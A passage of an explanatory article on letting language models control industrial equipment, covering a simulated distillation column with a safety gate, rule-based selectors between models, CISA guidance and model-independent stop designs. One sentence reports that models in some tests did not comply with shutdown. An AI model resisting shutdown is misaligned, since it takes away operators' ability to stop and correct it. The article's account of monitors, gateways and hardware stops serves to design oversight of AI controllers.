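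The models in this study are now old, and newer ones may be faster and make fewer of these mistakes. Such models are also better suited to slower processes. *From Detection to Action* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, cites a 2023 study in which a language model controlled a building's heating and air conditioning about as well as a reinforcement-learning controller did.

### A simulated distillation column

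More recently, *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) simulated a column that separates two liquids. Every five minutes, a language model chose target purities for the top and bottom products, and a conventional controller tried to reach them by making the fast corrections. Rosenthal compared this arrangement with the same type of controller without a language model.

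When the column had to move to unusual targets, the language model reduced the accumulated error to about a third of the conventional controller's in the best group of cases. But when the column only had to hold steady against disturbances, it made the error about ten times as large. Rosenthal recommends conventional control for steady operation and a language model only where the plant needs a new plan.

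In some runs, the model stopped maintaining the required purity altogether. To limit such failures, Rosenthal added a fixed-rule gate. It copied the current state of the simulated column, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets, and checked nine safety limits. If the copy broke any of them, the gate blocked the proposal and kept the last accepted targets. At one operating point, the gate cut the worst run's error from 11.5 to 0.77, compared with about 0.38 for the conventional controller.

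The gate checked each proposal separately, so it missed the start of a slow decline and intervened only once the plant was within 30 minutes of a limit. Some of the plant's targets also left no margin for small variations. Of 590 interventions in one series of runs, 534 occurred where the required purity was exactly at a safety limit. If a plant's target and its lowest permitted purity are both 99 percent, any small dip counts as a violation. At one operating point, the gate blocked the first proposal every time. The gate also corrected 318 harmful proposals, and the two counts may overlap, so some of the 534 interventions may have been needed.

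A real plant would be harder to protect because a real column would differ from any model of it. In the simulation, the gate's copy matched the column perfectly because both ran the same model.

Adding one line to the model's instructions reduced the abandoned specifications from six runs in ten to none. That is encouraging, but ten clean runs are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 percent. Rosenthal had also asked for the model's step-by-step reasoning to be off, but the hosting company's software left it on. A manufacturer that rents a model over the internet could meet the same problem, or an unannounced update, and end up running something other than what it tested.

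### Fixed rules between models

When several models control one plant, their commands can conflict. In *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, Nogueira and Skogestad (2026) give each control loop its own small language model and use fixed rules to choose between the models' commands. They tested this on dairy barn ventilation in a four-day scenario, with a decision every five minutes.

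Suppose one model outputs a fan speed of 30 percent to keep the barn warm, and another outputs 60 percent to remove damp air. A rule that always takes the higher speed runs the fan at 60 percent, whatever reasons accompany the outputs. Conventional control systems have long used such selectors, and engineers can test every case.

The rule resolves the conflict without checking whether either number is correct. If the damp-air model mistakenly outputs 10 percent, the selector chooses 30 and the air stays damp. The system would still need a humidity limit that raises the fan speed directly.

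Nogueira and Skogestad also tried a language model as the coordinator, at a slower pace. They store a written reason with each decision, which helps people reading the log later, but a plausible reason isn't evidence that the number was right.

### The guidance of December 2025

CISA writes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control, because they can invent plausible but false information. Its partner agencies, including those of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, are also cautious about such systems.

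The guidance applies to critical infrastructure and, unlike the EU's machinery rules, is voluntary. Its main recommendations for active control are:

- Limit AI control of equipment without a person in the loop, because of safety and delays.
- Make sure that conventional automation or manual control can take over.
- Decide in advance how poor the AI's results must be before that happens.
- Compare its outputs with other sensors, and record them under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines.

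The agencies worry that with direct AI control, "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them".

The accelerator assistant is broadly consistent with this advice, since an operator approves its changes and other systems protect the machine. Google's cooling system and the Fadhili agents are harder to judge because they act without approval of each step. The guidance recommends limiting such control but doesn't forbid it, and both systems keep the conventional safety functions. CISA also prefers designs that send data out of the plant without giving an AI system lasting access to the plant. This is partly why Google's system, whose cloud service sent commands back every five minutes, needs a good local check.

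### Approval at machine speed

The best argument for letting a model act directly is that asking a person first may add little protection. Google's system made a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day. Spending two minutes checking each one would take an operator 9.6 hours a day. If one action in 1,000 were bad, the operator would see a bad one about every three and a half days and approve the rest. Research on automation complacency suggests that many people would stop looking closely long before then.

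Approval also delays the action. If an operator takes four minutes to approve a response, the readings it is based on are four minutes old, and the next proposal arrives a minute later. This is why ordinary controllers have always acted without permission. A thermostat's owner sets the temperature range but doesn't approve each time the heating turns on.

Approving a plan that covers many actions makes more sense than approving each action. In the accelerator experiment, each magnet device stopped at 30 positions in each direction for about six seconds per position, which meant roughly 60 commands in six minutes. Nobody could usefully approve those one by one. The operator approved the program beforehand, when there was time to read it, and the value and rate limits had to protect the machine while it ran.

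A plant can test whether operators review proposals before approving them. It could occasionally send an operator a harmful proposal that the control system would block anyway, and count how many the operator rejects. It could also record how long each approval takes, since an operator who approves a 200-line program in four seconds hasn't read it. If operators approve most of the harmful proposals, the plant should stop counting approval as a safeguard and rely on tighter automatic limits.

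Letting the model control the process directly seems reasonable when the process is slow and has good measurements, tested limits and a working fallback. People can then approve the limits and each new version of the model. If a system writes a new procedure for every request, a person still needs to approve each one, because nobody has tested it before. In both cases, if the person doesn't answer, the plant should keep its previous settings or use the fallback, provided that is safe.

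### A stop that doesn't need the model

If a stop works by sending the model an instruction, the model has to receive it, interpret it correctly and act in time. The heater test shows how long that might take. The connection may have failed, or the stop may be needed because the model has misread the situation. In some tests, models have also not complied with shutdown. A plant doesn't need to know why this happens if its stop works regardless of what the model does.

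Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, draw on several such systems at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility near Chicago. They recommend treating a language model as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller". Written instructions may tell the model to respect a limit, but they don't enforce it. The equipment or its control software should therefore refuse any command outside the permitted range and let a human operator override the model immediately.

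One proposal is to send all of a model's commands through a gateway that is read-only by default and opens only the controls a task needs. The restriction holds even if a faulty program tries to open its own connection. An operator could then cut off access at the gateway without the model's cooperation.

Switching off a learned controller doesn't necessarily make the plant safe, because the controller's last command may still be in force. If somebody switches off its computer when the tank is at 60 centimetres and the valve is fully open, the level keeps rising by 2 centimetres a second, and 20 seconds later the tank overflows at 100 centimetres. The stop therefore has to close the valve as well.

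Operators also need confirmation from the equipment that it has stopped. Du and colleagues note that long tasks may continue in the background after a conversation with the model ends, and that a request to cancel a task isn't proof that it has stopped. The valve light at Three Mile Island misled operators in the same way. A screen should therefore show that the motor is at rest, not only that someone sent a stop command.

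One design at the same facility has a partial safeguard. Its control software runs only one operation at a time, so it rejects a model's command to move equipment during a measurement. But it can't detect a person or another program using the equipment through a different route. BAIT MCP, the server that passes on the commands, also has no approval step. Its designers left approval to the program the operator uses, so that it would be visible and consistent. If someone connects a program without an approval step, the model can move equipment without review. The server would be safer if it rejected commands without proof of approval.

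Some equipment also needs a stop that responds before anyone could reach the gateway. Saqib, Toy and colleagues (2025) describe one for the Advanced Light Source's upgrade in *ALS-U AR RF Equipment Protection System*. It monitors the high-power radio equipment that drives the electrons and turns off the power when it detects an anomaly. The main logic runs on an industrial controller, so a language model isn't involved in the decision.

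Language models can still help to design a stop. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, used one to turn a safety standard into a rule for a robot cell. While the robot runs, ordinary software applies the rule:

distance to the person ≥ maximum closing speed × response time + braking margin

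If a person is too close, the robot makes a category 1 stop. The rule is fixed, but a learned model still has to find the person in the camera image. The prototype has two computers in case one fails, but if both use the same model, both can miss the same person.

The rule also needs an engineer's review, because ordinary software would apply it exactly even where the distance it gives is too short. The response time leaves out braking, and Huang and colleagues suggest a margin of 1.5 times the robot's braking distance. Suppose the robot approaches at 1 metre a second, takes 0.1 seconds to respond and then brakes evenly for 0.4 seconds, covering 0.2 metres as it brakes. If a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres a second, the rule requires 2.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.56 metres. But the person covers another 0.64 metres while the robot brakes, so the two need 0.26 + 0.64 + 0.2 = 1.1 metres to avoid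 meeting before the robot stops.
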